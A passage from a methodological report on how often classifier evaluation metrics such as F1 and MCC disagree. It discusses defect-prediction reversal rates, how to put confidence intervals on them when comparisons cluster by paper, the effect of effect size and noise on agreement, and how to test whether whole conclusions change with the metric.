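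In an example based on one of the paper's constructions, half the answers to each of two tasks are wrong. Score A gives right answers a 4 and wrong answers a 5 on the first task, and an 8 and a 9 on the second, so its AUC is 1 on each task. When the tasks are mixed equally, wrong answers from the first task rank below right answers from the second. This is one of four equally common kinds of comparison between a wrong and a right answer, so the AUC falls to 0.75. If score B has an AUC of 0.80 on each task and in the mix, A is better on both tasks separately but worse on the two together.

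Movahhedrad and colleagues removed this kind of reversal by converting each score to a rank within its task. On the second half of the data, 66 pairs reversed even though one score was better on every task, and none of them did after the conversion. The total number of pairs that depended on the mix fell only from 422 to 347, because many scores were better on some tasks and worse on others.

The results also depended on how the researchers marked answers. In the original labels for the conversation task, an answer was correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Of the 62 reversals in the first half of the data, only 13 also appeared in the second half under all three ways of marking answers.

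The problem was smaller for image classification. Movahhedrad and colleagues made 18 comparisons between confidence scores for one image classifier, using pictures damaged by noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion. In 15 of these, one score was better on all four kinds of damage and on every mix of them.

The 70% figure is not comparable with the 22% in defect prediction because it is the share of pairs that reverse in at least one possible mix of cases, including extreme ones. The 22% is the share that actually reversed when the metric changed on a fixed data set. The study adds that an agreement rate between metrics may hold only for the mix of cases in the test data. If a new mix reverses the order under one metric but not under another, a concordant pair becomes discordant without any change to the classifiers.

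### Which rates can be compared

Two agreement rates measure the same thing only if they involve the same two metrics, compare the classifiers in each pair on the same test data, and treat ties alike. The F1 and MCC results for rain forecasts, sentiment and crime prediction come closest to the defect prediction figure. The sentiment and crime results include only 21 and 15 comparisons, so a few more or fewer reversals would change their rates considerably. The table lists the main studies and what probably influenced each result most.

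| Study | Metrics | What it compared | Result | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferri and colleagues | Accuracy and AUC | Six algorithms on 30 data sets | Spearman's correlation of 0.70 | Mixes results from different test folds |
| Gösgens and colleagues | F1 and MCC | Six thresholds of one rain model | 96.6% agreement | Both metrics probably peak at similar thresholds |
| Gösgens and colleagues | Accuracy and balanced accuracy | The same six thresholds | 3.5% agreement | The metrics favour opposite ends of the range |
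| Zhou and colleagues | AUC and average precision | A new risk model and an old one in 3,200 scenarios | 79.5% to 96.1% agreement | The new model is usually ahead on both metrics |
| Bi and colleagues | AUC and area under the precision–recall curve | 26 algorithms on 301 networks | About 75% to 90% agreement | The second metric gives more weight to the top of the ranking |
| *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* | Overlap and precision | Eight methods on six data sets | About 92% agreement, falling to 52% | Copied predictions inflate statistical significance |
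| Li | Each of 18 metrics separately | Six models at 156 levels of prevalence | AUC ranks models most consistently | Measures stability, with a fixed threshold for every metric except AUC |
| Movahhedrad and colleagues | AUC only | 595 pairs of uncertainty scores | 30% of pairs keep their order in every mix | Counts a reversal in any possible mix |

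## Putting a margin of error on the rate

Yao and Shepperd's figure of 21.95% comes from one set of papers, and a different set would give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The usual formula for a percentage's confidence interval treats every comparison as independent, like separate coin tosses. Comparisons between classifiers overlap heavily, so the formula gives a range that is much too narrow.

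### The printed interval

In the June 2021 version of their paper, Yao and Shepperd give a 95% interval of 0.219 to 0.220 and attribute its narrowness to the large number of observations. But it is too narrow even for 12,471 independent comparisons. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent observations is √[p(1 − p)/n], which for 2,737 reversals is

√(0.2195 × 0.7805 / 12,471) = 0.0037

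A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 0.212 to 0.227. Yao and Shepperd name the Agresti–Coull method, which adds about two reversals and two agreements to the data before the calculation. With a sample this large, that method gives the same interval to three decimals. An interval as narrow as the printed one would need roughly 700,000 independent comparisons.

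The slip seems to affect only that interval. The paper's interval for the odds ratio of 4.11 between small and large F1 differences is 3.65 to 4.64, which matches the standard formula. But that formula also assumes independence, so this interval is probably too narrow as well.

### Why 45 comparisons are worth fewer than 45 observations

Ten classifiers on one data set give 45 comparisons, but each metric gives only ten scores. If A has a higher F1 than B, and B has a higher F1 than C, then A must have a higher F1 than C, so the third comparison adds no information. Likewise, if MCC ranks the first two pairs the same way as F1, it must rank the third the same way, and if it reverses both, it must reverse the third.

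One unusual score can also change many comparisons at once. Suppose F1 and MCC rank ten classifiers identically, except that the classifier with the highest F1 has the lowest MCC. All nine comparisons involving that classifier are then discordant, which is 20% of the 45 comparisons.

When the two rankings are unrelated and have no ties, the standard formula for the variance of Kendall's tau gives the exact effect of this overlap. With t classifiers, the variance of the concordance rate is (2t + 5)/9 times what it would be if the comparisons were independent. For ten classifiers the factor is 2.8, so the 45 comparisons give about the same precision as 16 independent ones.

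Comparisons on different data sets can be related too. Researchers usually run the same classifiers on every data set in a paper and set their thresholds the same way. If one classifier flags far more files than the others, it may cause reversals throughout the paper. Data sets also recur across papers. Six of the eight papers in Yao and Shepperd's 2020 study used NASA data, so a NASA project that produces many reversals could affect several of them.

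The research team may matter as well. Destefanis and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis in which the team was a major source of variation in defect prediction results. Critics later argued that the effect was weaker than it seemed, because research groups and data sets were related. *Authors' Reply to “Comments on ‘Researcher Bias’”* responds that the critics used only 21% of the data, and that the research group still mattered more than the type of classifier. This dispute is about performance scores, and nobody seems to have studied whether reversals also vary by team. Some teams appear more than once among the 38 papers. Bowes and colleagues wrote three of them and Amasaki wrote two, which together supply 1,575 comparisons.

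### The design effect

Statisticians developed the design effect for surveys that sample people in groups. It is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers tested on several texts by the same person. If each group has m observations, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

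where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

Here the groups are papers. The 38 papers have a mean of 328 comparisons each. With an assumed ρ of 0.05, the calculation is:

- Design effect: 1 + 327 × 0.05 = 17.4
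- Effective sample size: 12,471 / 17.4, or about 720
- Standard error: √(0.2195 × 0.7805 / 720) = 0.0154
- 95% interval: about 19% to 25%

Even a correlation as small as 0.05 has a large effect because each paper contributes so many comparisons. At that correlation, the underlying reversal rate has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across papers, so roughly two-thirds of papers would have rates between 13% and 31%.

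Neither of Yao and Shepperd's papers estimates ρ, so 0.05 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20, although groups of students may be a poor guide to groups of classifier comparisons. The correlation can be far higher, as in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, where each rule generates about 45 questions on average and ρ is about 0.9. The design effect is therefore about 40, which widens a margin of error of ±1.2 percentage points to ±7.5. With the wider margin, three leading language models that had scored within a point of each other could no longer be distinguished statistically.

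The calculation above also assumes that every paper is the same size, when in fact four papers supply 51% of the comparisons. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version for unequal groups:

design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1) × mean size − 1]ρ

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. The counts in the 2021 paper's appendix give a CV of about 1.46. The term (CV² + 1) × mean size is about 1,040, which is the average size of the paper that a randomly chosen comparison comes from. This is much larger than the mean size of about 330 because large papers contribute more comparisons. With ρ still at 0.05, the design effect is 53, the effective sample size is about 236, and the interval is 17% to 27%.

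The table shows how the interval depends on ρ.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample, equal papers | Interval | Effective sample, actual sizes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,471 | 21.2% to 22.7% | 12,471 | 21.2% to 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 2,919 | 20.4% to 23.4% | 1,095 | 19.5% to 24.4% |
| 0.05 | 718 | 18.9% to 25.0% | 236 | 16.7% to 27.2% |
| 0.20 | 188 | 16.0% to 27.9% | 60 | 11.5% to 32.4% |

Even in the last row, the interval stays above 11%, so reversals are common under all of these assumptions. But the interval is too wide to support a claim such as "more than a fifth".

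These intervals are approximate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which estimates the variation between groups directly. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that a single correlation is less informative when groups differ in size or the data have several levels of dependence. Both problems apply here because the comparisons share classifiers, data sets and papers.

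The formula can be inaccurate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) used 25,028 partial answers to 500 questions to study how reliably a threshold can be set. The formula gave an effective sample size of 812, but the variation across resamples of whole questions implied about 1,300.

### Resampling whole papers

Resampling makes it possible to calculate an interval without assuming a value for ρ. For the 38 papers, the steps are:

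1. Draw 38 papers at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every comparison from each paper drawn, and calculate the reversal rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

Resampling whole papers keeps related comparisons together. The largest paper, with 1,890 comparisons, would be missing from about 36% of the draws and appear two or more times in others, so the interval would reflect how much the result depends on that paper. Resampling individual comparisons would break up the papers and give roughly the same narrow interval as the binomial formula.

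*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses a formula for the same purpose, the clustered standard error. For a reversal rate it amounts to

√[Σ(d − m × p)²] / n

where d is the number of reversals in a paper, m is its number of comparisons, p is the overall rate, n is the total number of comparisons, and the sum runs over all the papers. If the reversal rate in the largest paper were ten percentage points above the overall rate, that paper would have 189 more reversals than expected. It would then make the standard error at least 189/12,471, or 0.015, which is four times the binomial figure.

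Both methods work best with many groups of similar size. The 38 papers contribute such unequal numbers of comparisons that, when every comparison has equal weight, they are equivalent to only about 12 papers of equal size, and the interval may still be too narrow. A simple check is to leave out each of the largest papers in turn and see how much the rate changes.

Resampling papers doesn't account for data sets that appear in several papers. Researchers could resample data sets instead, keeping all the comparisons on each one together, but they would first have to match data sets that different papers call by different names. They could also use a two-way clustered standard error, which adds the variance clustered by paper to the variance clustered by data set, then subtracts the variance clustered by combinations of the two to avoid counting it twice.

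For a single benchmark, the data sets are usually the only groups available to resample. Ten classifiers on ten data sets give 450 pairwise comparisons but only ten groups. With one data set, resampling by data set is impossible, and the 45 comparisons can't show how much the rate would vary on other data.

The data that Yao and Shepperd posted as *The impact of using biased classification performance metrics on software defect prediction* should allow others to run the resampling by paper.

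### Weighting by comparison or by paper

The pooled rate gives every comparison the same weight, so the largest paper counts 315 times as much as the smallest, which has six comparisons. The main alternative is to calculate the rate for each paper and average the 38 rates.

Weighting by paper can give a more precise overall rate, even though a single paper's rate is very imprecise when it is based on only six comparisons. The extra comparisons in a large paper mostly make the estimate of that paper's own rate more precise and add little information about other papers. If ρ is 0.05, the margin of error is about ±5.3 percentage points when weighting by comparison and ±3.6 when weighting by paper. The two margins are about equal when ρ is 0.01, and weighting by comparison is more precise only below that.

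A compromise is to weight each paper by its effective sample size, m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With ρ at 0.05, the largest paper has a weight of 19.8, about four times the smallest paper's 4.8. The margin of error is then about ±3.4 points, slightly narrower than when papers are weighted equally.

The two averages differ in more than precision, because they estimate different probabilities. Weighting by comparison estimates the chance that a comparison picked at random from all those published would reverse. Weighting by paper estimates the chance of a reversal when a paper is picked at random and then a comparison within it, which is closer to how people read research. The two averages could differ if comparisons in the large benchmarks reverse more often than those in the small papers promoting a new method. Reporting each paper's rate and number of comparisons lets readers calculate either average.

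### Which papers the interval describes

The 21.95% rate has no sampling error as a description of the 38 papers, because Yao and Shepperd counted every usable comparison. Readers need an interval only to generalise the rate to other papers, and the interval applies only to papers that resemble those in the sample.

All 38 papers reported both F1 and MCC, which is unusual. In the audit by Destefanis and colleagues, at least 44 (72%) of the 61 papers that used F1 did not report MCC. Resampling the 38 papers can't show how often results would reverse in papers that report F1 without MCC.

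The selection could bias the rate in either direction. Researchers who know that the two metrics often conflict may be more likely to report both, which would raise the rate. Others may add MCC only when it also favours their new method, which would lower the rate. A larger sample selected the same way would narrow the interval but would not remove this bias.

It would be better to draw a random sample of papers that use F1 and calculate MCC for those that omit it. Precision, recall and prevalence determine MCC, except in a few cases where a metric is undefined. Yao and Shepperd suggest deriving missing metrics this way for meta-analyses, and cite DConfusion, a tool that reconstructs confusion matrices from published scores. In the audit, 43 of the 97 classifier papers reported precision and 52 reported recall, so the method could work for many papers that don't report MCC. It would still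 miss papers that give neither the prevalence nor enough detail about the data to look it up, and some of the calculated MCC values would be inexact because the published scores are averaged over folds.

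## How effect size and noise shape the rate

A concordance rate, however precise, describes only the comparisons that went into it. Two metrics agree more often when the classifiers differ more in performance and the scores are less noisy.

### From correlation to agreement

Suppose we take many pairs of classifiers and record the difference between the two scores under each metric. If these differences follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation r, they have the same sign with probability

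1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Statisticians usually call this result Sheppard's theorem, although Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, note that Stieltjes proposed it earlier.

O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short geometric proof of the formula. Let the difference under the first metric be G and the difference under the second be rG + √(1 − r²)G′, where G and G′ are independent standard normal variables. The two differences then have correlation r. The point (G, G′) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The first difference is positive if that direction is within 90 degrees of the vector (1, 0), and the second if it is within 90 degrees of the vector (r, √(1 − r²)). The angle between these vectors is arccos(r), so the signs differ with probability arccos(r)/π and agree with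 probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation between the differences | Same sign | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.77 | 78.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.90 | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% | 4.5% |

The 22% reversal rate in defect prediction corresponds to a correlation of 0.77, which many researchers would consider strong. Even at a correlation of 0.99, about 4.5% of comparisons are reversed, because when differences are normally distributed around zero, many are small enough for a slight disturbance to reverse them.

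We can easily meet the zero-mean assumption by choosing the order of the two classifiers at random for each pair, since that order is arbitrary. The normality assumption matters more because it determines how many differences are close to zero.

### Weak baselines raise agreement

Now suppose one classifier is truly better than the other on both metrics, by two standard errors on each. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. Suppose also that the errors in the two metrics are independent, as they would be if each metric used a separate test set. Each metric then favours the better classifier with probability 0.977, and the probability that they agree is

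0.977² + 0.023² = 0.956

The metrics agree on which classifier is better about 96% of the time, even though their errors are unrelated. The table gives the rate of agreement for other true differences between the classifiers.

| True difference on both metrics, in standard errors | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% |
| 1 | 73.3% |
| 2 | 95.6% |
| 3 | 99.7% |

If we collect many pairs of classifiers that differ by two standard errors and order each pair at random, the correlation between the two metrics' differences is 0.8. The arcsine formula gives an agreement rate of 80% for that correlation, but it doesn't apply here because none of the true differences are near zero. The metrics agree on 96% of these pairs, whereas they would agree on 80% in a benchmark with the same correlation where the formula holds.

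Adding a weak baseline to a benchmark raises agreement in the same way. Suppose two metrics agree on seven of the ten pairs formed by five evenly matched classifiers. A sixth classifier that loses to all the others on both metrics adds five concordant pairs, which raises the rate from 70% to 12/15, or 80%. The random guesser in Li's crime prediction data had this effect. Yao and Shepperd kept every reported result in their 2021 sample, including simple baselines that researchers had included only for comparison. The metrics may therefore agree on fewer than 78% of the comparisons between the other classifiers in those papers.

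*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of systems can matter. It compares a language model's scores for research reports with the preferences of human experts, who ranked reports from six AI systems. The table shows how often the model agreed with an expert and how often two experts agreed with each other for different selections of systems.

| Systems compared | Model and expert | Two experts |
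|---|---|---|
| Two of very different quality | 83.7% | 73.1% |
| Three of different quality | 71.4% | 64.1% |
| All six | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| The three best | 44.6% | 57.0% |
| The two best | 43.4% | 55.3% |

The same model can agree with experts 84% or 43% of the time, depending on which two systems are compared. Agreement can fall well below 50% because ties were allowed, and a tie given by only one side counts as a disagreement. The experts' rankings produced 600 pairwise judgments across the 15 possible pairs of six systems, or only about 40 per pair on average. The percentages for individual pairs are therefore imprecise, but a gap of 40 points is too large to attribute to that alone.

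The quality of the systems can matter as well as the distance between them. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, damaged the output of translation systems, for example by deleting a random word, and checked whether each metric scored the original higher. Metrics did this less reliably when the original translation was poor. The most reliable metric also varied from one translation system to another.

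### One metric on two test sets

A concordance rate of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifier that scores higher on one test set would also score higher on a fresh one under the same metric. Researchers could measure this by retesting the same classifiers.

Suppose the true differences between classifiers are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation twice that of the noise. If the noise has a variance of 1, the true differences have a variance of 4 and the measured differences a variance of 5. Only the true differences carry over to a new test set, so the correlation between the differences measured on the two test sets is 4/5. By the arcsine formula, they have the same sign only 79.5% of the time, even though the metric is the same.

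| Spread of true differences, relative to noise | Correlation between test sets | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 79.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 91.1% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 95.5% |

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) measured self-agreement for metrics that score computer-written summaries of news articles. They repeatedly drew two random samples of articles, ranked the same systems on each, and compared the rankings. With 100 articles per sample, Kendall's tau was typically between 0.6 and 0.8, which means the rankings agreed on about 80% to 90% of pairs of systems. With samples as large as the full test set of 11,490 articles, the rankings hardly changed. Human ratings, which were available for only 100 articles, reached a tau of about 0.80 to 0.85.

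Researchers in information retrieval use the term "swap rate" for the share of comparisons in which two search systems change order when tested on a different set of queries. The swap rate is 100% minus self-agreement, so a self-agreement of 79.5% gives a swap rate of 20.5%.

A swap shows that at least one of the two results has the wrong sign, but not which one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin study a related problem, the type S error, in which a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign. If the true difference is half a standard error, a measured difference has the wrong sign 31% of the time. Among results significant at the 5% level, about 9% have the wrong sign. But those results also exaggerate the difference, because an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, almost four times the true difference, to be significant.

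Sign errors are less common than swaps because a swap can come from an error on either test set. When the true differences have twice the spread of the noise, about 15% of measured differences have the wrong sign.

### Why self-agreement is not a direct benchmark

F1 and MCC are normally computed from the same predictions, so their noise is largely shared. If a test set happens to contain positives that are easy for classifier A, A's scores rise on both metrics. Two separate test sets have independent noise, so subtracting the swap rate from the reversal rate between two metrics does not isolate the effect of the metrics.

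Two metrics can agree with each other on the same predictions more often than either agrees with itself on fresh data. F1 and the Jaccard coefficient, for example, always rank classifiers the same way on a given set of predictions, but each might reproduce its own ranking on fresh data only 80% of the time.

Even when the noise is independent, a metric can agree with another measure more often than with itself if the other measure is less noisy. In the example with 79.5% self-agreement, a noise-free version of the metric would agree with the noisy one 85% of the time. This may partly explain why the language model in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other on the two most different systems. But noise in the human ratings limits how well any metric can appear to do, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system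 level* (2021) points out.

Self-agreement measures how far a single comparison can be trusted under one metric. If a fresh test set would change which classifier has the higher F1 in one comparison in five, many published rankings are unreliable whichever metric researchers use. The choice of test set deserves about as much concern as the choice between F1 and MCC.

For defect prediction, we can estimate very roughly how often a fresh test set would reverse an F1 comparison. The median F1 difference in Yao and Shepperd's sample was 0.060. If the differences were normal with mean zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.089. Their simulation gave a standard deviation of 0.035, so with ten cross-validation scores per classifier, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.016. On these figures, about 8% of comparisons would reverse, or 16% if the noise were twice as large.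 The 16% figure may be closer, because cross-validation folds share most of their training data and so understate the noise.

Researchers who have the individual predictions can make a fairer comparison by randomly splitting each test set in half and measuring three agreement rates between the halves: F1 with F1, MCC with MCC, and F1 with MCC. Shared noise doesn't inflate these rates, because the halves contain different cases. Suppose the first two rates are both 79.5%. If the third is also 79.5%, the metrics rank the classifiers' true performance alike under the normal model. If it is 75.6%, the correlation between the true differences in F1 and MCC is 0.9, and without noise the metrics would agree on about 86% of pairs. All three rates will be lower than they would be on full-sized test sets, because each half contains fewer cases.

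### Minimum differences and agreement curves

Signs discard the size of a lead and its uncertainty, but they can be compared across metrics without a common scale. F1 and MCC have different ranges, but stretching or compressing either one would leave every sign unchanged. Anyone using a method that relies on the size of the difference must decide how to compare a gap in one metric with a gap in the other.

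The simplest remedy is to set a minimum difference and count a comparison as concordant or discordant only if the differences on both metrics exceed it. The remaining comparisons are classed as near-ties. In defect prediction, a single cut-off would treat F1 and MCC about equally, since their median differences are 0.060 and 0.068. For metrics with less similar scales, a cut-off based on a multiple of each metric's standard error would make more sense.

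Requiring a minimum difference almost always raises the agreement rate, sometimes by a lot. For the metric that agrees with itself on 79.5% of pairs, keeping only the pairs with a statistically significant difference on both test sets raises agreement above 99% but leaves only about 24% of the pairs. The higher rate is correct for those pairs but doesn't measure agreement on the other 76%, so researchers need to report how many comparisons the cut-off removed.

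Plotting agreement against effect size avoids having to choose a cut-off. Deutsch and colleagues did this for summarisation metrics, comparing each metric with human ratings. One of the metrics, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare a summary with one written by a person. In one data set, its tau with the human ratings was 0.77 across all pairs of systems, but only 0.42 across the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores. These values correspond to agreement on about 88% and 71% of pairs, although the second figure is based on only 24 pairs.

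ROUGE-1, which counts the words that the two summaries share, did worse. Deutsch and colleagues found that recent papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 points. Among pairs of systems that differed by less than that, tau was 0.08 in one data set and 0.0 in the other, so ROUGE-1 agreed with the human ratings about as often as chance would. Across all pairs, tau was 0.45 and 0.73. ROUGE-1 had looked fairly reliable mainly because many pairs had large score gaps and were easy to rank.

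The normal model also predicts the shape of such a curve. If one metric shows a gap of u standard deviations, the other agrees with probability

Φ(r × u / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.77, agreement is 55% for a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, 73% for 0.5, 89% for 1 and 99% for 2. Dividing the comparisons into thirds by the size of the gap should give reversal rates of about 40%, 21% and 5%, whereas Yao and Shepperd found 33%, 21% and 11%. So effect size matters in their data, but less than the model predicts.

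This may be because the spread of classifier scores differs across the 38 papers. An F1 difference of 0.03 is small in a benchmark where scores range from 0.2 to 0.7, but large in one where they all lie within 0.05 of each other. Pooling the two kinds of benchmark flattens the curve. Dividing each gap by the spread of scores on its data set before sorting would show whether this explains the difference. Some large gaps may also come from comparing classifiers that flag very different numbers of files, since F1 and MCC can conflict strongly in such comparisons.

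### Sorting by each metric in turn

The metric used for sorting can change how a curve looks. Yao and Shepperd sorted by the F1 gap alone, so a reversal with a large F1 gap and a tiny MCC gap appears among the large differences, even though sorting by MCC would put it among the smallest.

Under the normal model, the two curves are identical when each gap is measured in standard deviations. A clear difference between them would therefore show that one metric produces large gaps where the other produces small ones. A grid of reversal rates, with thirds of the F1 difference on one axis and thirds of the MCC difference on the other, would give more detail. Reversals where both gaps are large are the most serious, since each metric then gives a clearly higher score to a different classifier. Yao and Shepperd plotted the two differences against each other and found many extreme outliers, but they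 did not report such a grid.

### Weighting by magnitude

Another option is to keep every comparison but give larger differences more weight. The agreement rate then depends on how the weights are chosen, as the two earlier comparisons of logistic regression and naive Bayes show. In the concordant comparison, the gap is 0.2 on both F1 and MCC. In the discordant one, it is 0.5 on F1 and 0.1 on MCC. Counting both comparisons equally gives 50% agreement. Weighting each comparison by the product of its gaps gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.05), or 44%, while weighting by the smaller gap gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%.

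Familiar correlation coefficients already do a version of this. Xu and colleagues describe a general formula that assigns each pair of items a number a for the first variable and b for the second, and then calculates

Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

The result is Kendall's tau if a and b are the signs of the differences, Spearman's correlation if they are differences in rank, and Pearson's correlation if they are differences in score. Pearson's correlation can therefore be seen as a version of tau that gives more weight to larger differences.

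That weight makes it vulnerable to outliers. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) finds that one extreme system in an English–German machine translation data set was enough to give every metric it examined a correlation above 0.97 with human scores. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) similarly reports that including the uncorrected text as one of the systems raised the correlation for most metrics. Weighting by magnitude reduces the influence of near-ties, but it can give a weak baseline even more influence than it has in an ordinary concordance rate.

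### Giving partial credit

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, replace the sign with a p-value. Their method, soft pairwise accuracy, compares a translation metric with human ratings, but it could also compare two classifier metrics. For each pair of systems, they randomly swap the two systems' scores on individual sentences and recalculate the difference 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as the real one. It is close to 0 if the first system is clearly better, close to 1 if clearly worse, and about 0.5 if the two are level. The pair's score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the p-value from the metric and the p-value from the human ratings, and the final figure is the average over all pairs.

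| p-value under F1 | p-value under MCC | Sign count | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the metrics rank different classifiers higher, but neither shows a clear difference, so the pair loses little credit for the reversal. In the third, they rank the same classifier higher, but only F1 shows a clear lead, so the pair loses almost half its credit.

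Thompson and colleagues tested partial credit on six data sets from an annual translation competition. Its results were more stable than those from counting signs when some of the translation systems were left out, and it found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics on average. On one data set, counting signs gave 21 metrics only 11 distinct scores, while partial credit gave each metric a different score. In 2024 the competition adopted partial credit as its official measure for ranking metrics at the system level.

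Partial credit has a different chance level from a sign count. If the p-values under two metrics are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is 67%. If they are instead always close to 0 or 1, it is 50%. A score of 70% could therefore be barely above chance in one benchmark and well above it in another.

The method also requires each classifier's individual predictions, which results tables don't contain. For F1 and MCC, researchers would have to swap the two classifiers' predictions on randomly chosen cases and recalculate both metrics each time, since neither metric is an average over cases. Setting a minimum difference or plotting an agreement curve requires only the published scores.

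### A parallel from gene expression

Angelakis (2026), in *REDE*, provides a large example of how selecting by effect size changes an agreement rate. The study compares gene activity in tumours and healthy tissue from the same patients, using nine groups of patients, three each for pancreatic, breast and lung cancer. For each gene, Angelakis checked whether activity changed in the same direction in two groups with the same cancer.

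Across all genes, the direction matched for 57.6% to 78.4%, depending on the groups. Among genes with a statistically significant change in both groups, it matched for 85.6% to 98.7%. By our calculation from the overlaps Angelakis reports, these genes made up 14% to 44% of the total.

This is more like using one metric on two test sets than two metrics on the same predictions, because the same quantity is measured in different patients. But the groups also differed in measuring equipment and the make-up of their tissue samples, so some mismatches may be real differences rather than noise. That could explain why agreement among the significant genes was sometimes well below the 99% calculated earlier.

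Angelakis warns that the higher range, 85.6% to 98.7%, applies only to genes selected in both groups and doesn't show how many findings from one group would hold up in another. Of the genes that were significant in the starting group for each cancer, only 15.5% to 39.5% were significant in the same direction in both other groups. Among genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in that starting group, the figure was 50.1% to 84.3%. Reporting only the higher range would make the same data look much more favourable.

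## Testing whole conclusions instead of single pairs

A paper usually names a best method, ranks several, or reports that a new method is significantly better on average, rather than concluding that one classifier beat another on one data set. When the metric changes, many individual comparisons can reverse without changing the paper's conclusion, or a single reversal can change it. Researchers therefore have to test the conclusions directly, because an agreement rate for pairs doesn't show how often they change.

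### Replaying the decision rule

A decision rule is the procedure that turns a table of scores into a conclusion. It may be as simple as choosing the method with the highest average. We can test whether the conclusion depends on the metric by replaying the rule:

1. Write down the rule, including how the paper averages scores, which significance test and threshold it uses, and how it corrects for multiple tests.
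2. Apply the rule to the original metric and check that it gives the published conclusion.
3. Apply the same rule to the second metric, using the same predictions and data sets.
4. Compare the two conclusions.

The second step is easy to skip, but it matters because papers often leave out details of their rule. If the reconstructed rule doesn't reproduce the published conclusion, a change in the third step may come from the reconstruction.

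Some rules have several stages. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data. It ranks the methods on each data set and uses a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, it compares the methods in pairs and reports a top group whose members are not clearly different from one another. With five methods and ten data sets, the paper's formula gives a standard error of √[5 × 6/(6 × 10)], or 0.71, for the gap between two average ranks, so two methods must be about 1.4 places apart to count as different, before any correction for multiple tests. A replay should check whether the top group contains the same methods under both metrics.

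*Fourier Analysis of Parametrized Interactive Quantum Classifiers* (2026) ran the same Friedman test separately for four metrics. The models differed significantly on seven data sets in accuracy, F1 and recall, but on only six in precision. So on at least one data set, whether the test finds a significant difference depends on the metric.

### Three outcomes for each comparison

With a significance test, a comparison has three possible outcomes: A is better, B is better, or there is no clear difference. The outcomes under two metrics can therefore combine in nine ways.

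| First metric | Second metric: A better | Second metric: no clear difference | Second metric: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better | Same conclusion | Significance lost | Full reversal |
| No clear difference | Significance gained | Unclear on both | Significance gained |
| B better | Full reversal | Significance lost | Same conclusion |

Suppose a paper tests a new method against an old one on ten data sets and applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the ten differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the data sets where the new method loses. Under F1, the new method loses only once, with the second-smallest difference, so the sum is 2 and the p-value is 0.006. Under MCC, it loses on that data set and two others, with the second-, fifth- and eighth-smallest differences, so the sum is 15 and the p-value is 0.23.

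Only two of the ten comparisons (20%) are discordant, slightly below the 22% that Yao and Shepperd found in defect prediction, but the new method's gain is no longer significant. The new method still wins on seven data sets, so the old method hasn't become the better one. A reader told only that the conclusion "changed" might assume a full reversal.

Losing significance is weaker evidence of a conflict than a full reversal, because a p-value can cross 0.05 after a small change in the scores. It also doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Even large benchmarks fail to separate some pairs. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 27 methods on 142 data sets and finds a significant difference in 260 of the 351 pairs, which leaves about a quarter without one.

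Full reversals can also affect a whole ranking. *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (2023) uses the Scott-Knott ESD test to sort eight defect prediction models into groups with clearly different performance. The two metrics are ROI, which accounts for both the defects found and the cost of finding them, and recall@20%, which measures recall at a fixed inspection limit of 20%. The table shows each model's group, where 1 is the best.

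| Model | ROI | Recall@20% |
|---|---|---|
| EASC_NE | 1 | 5 |
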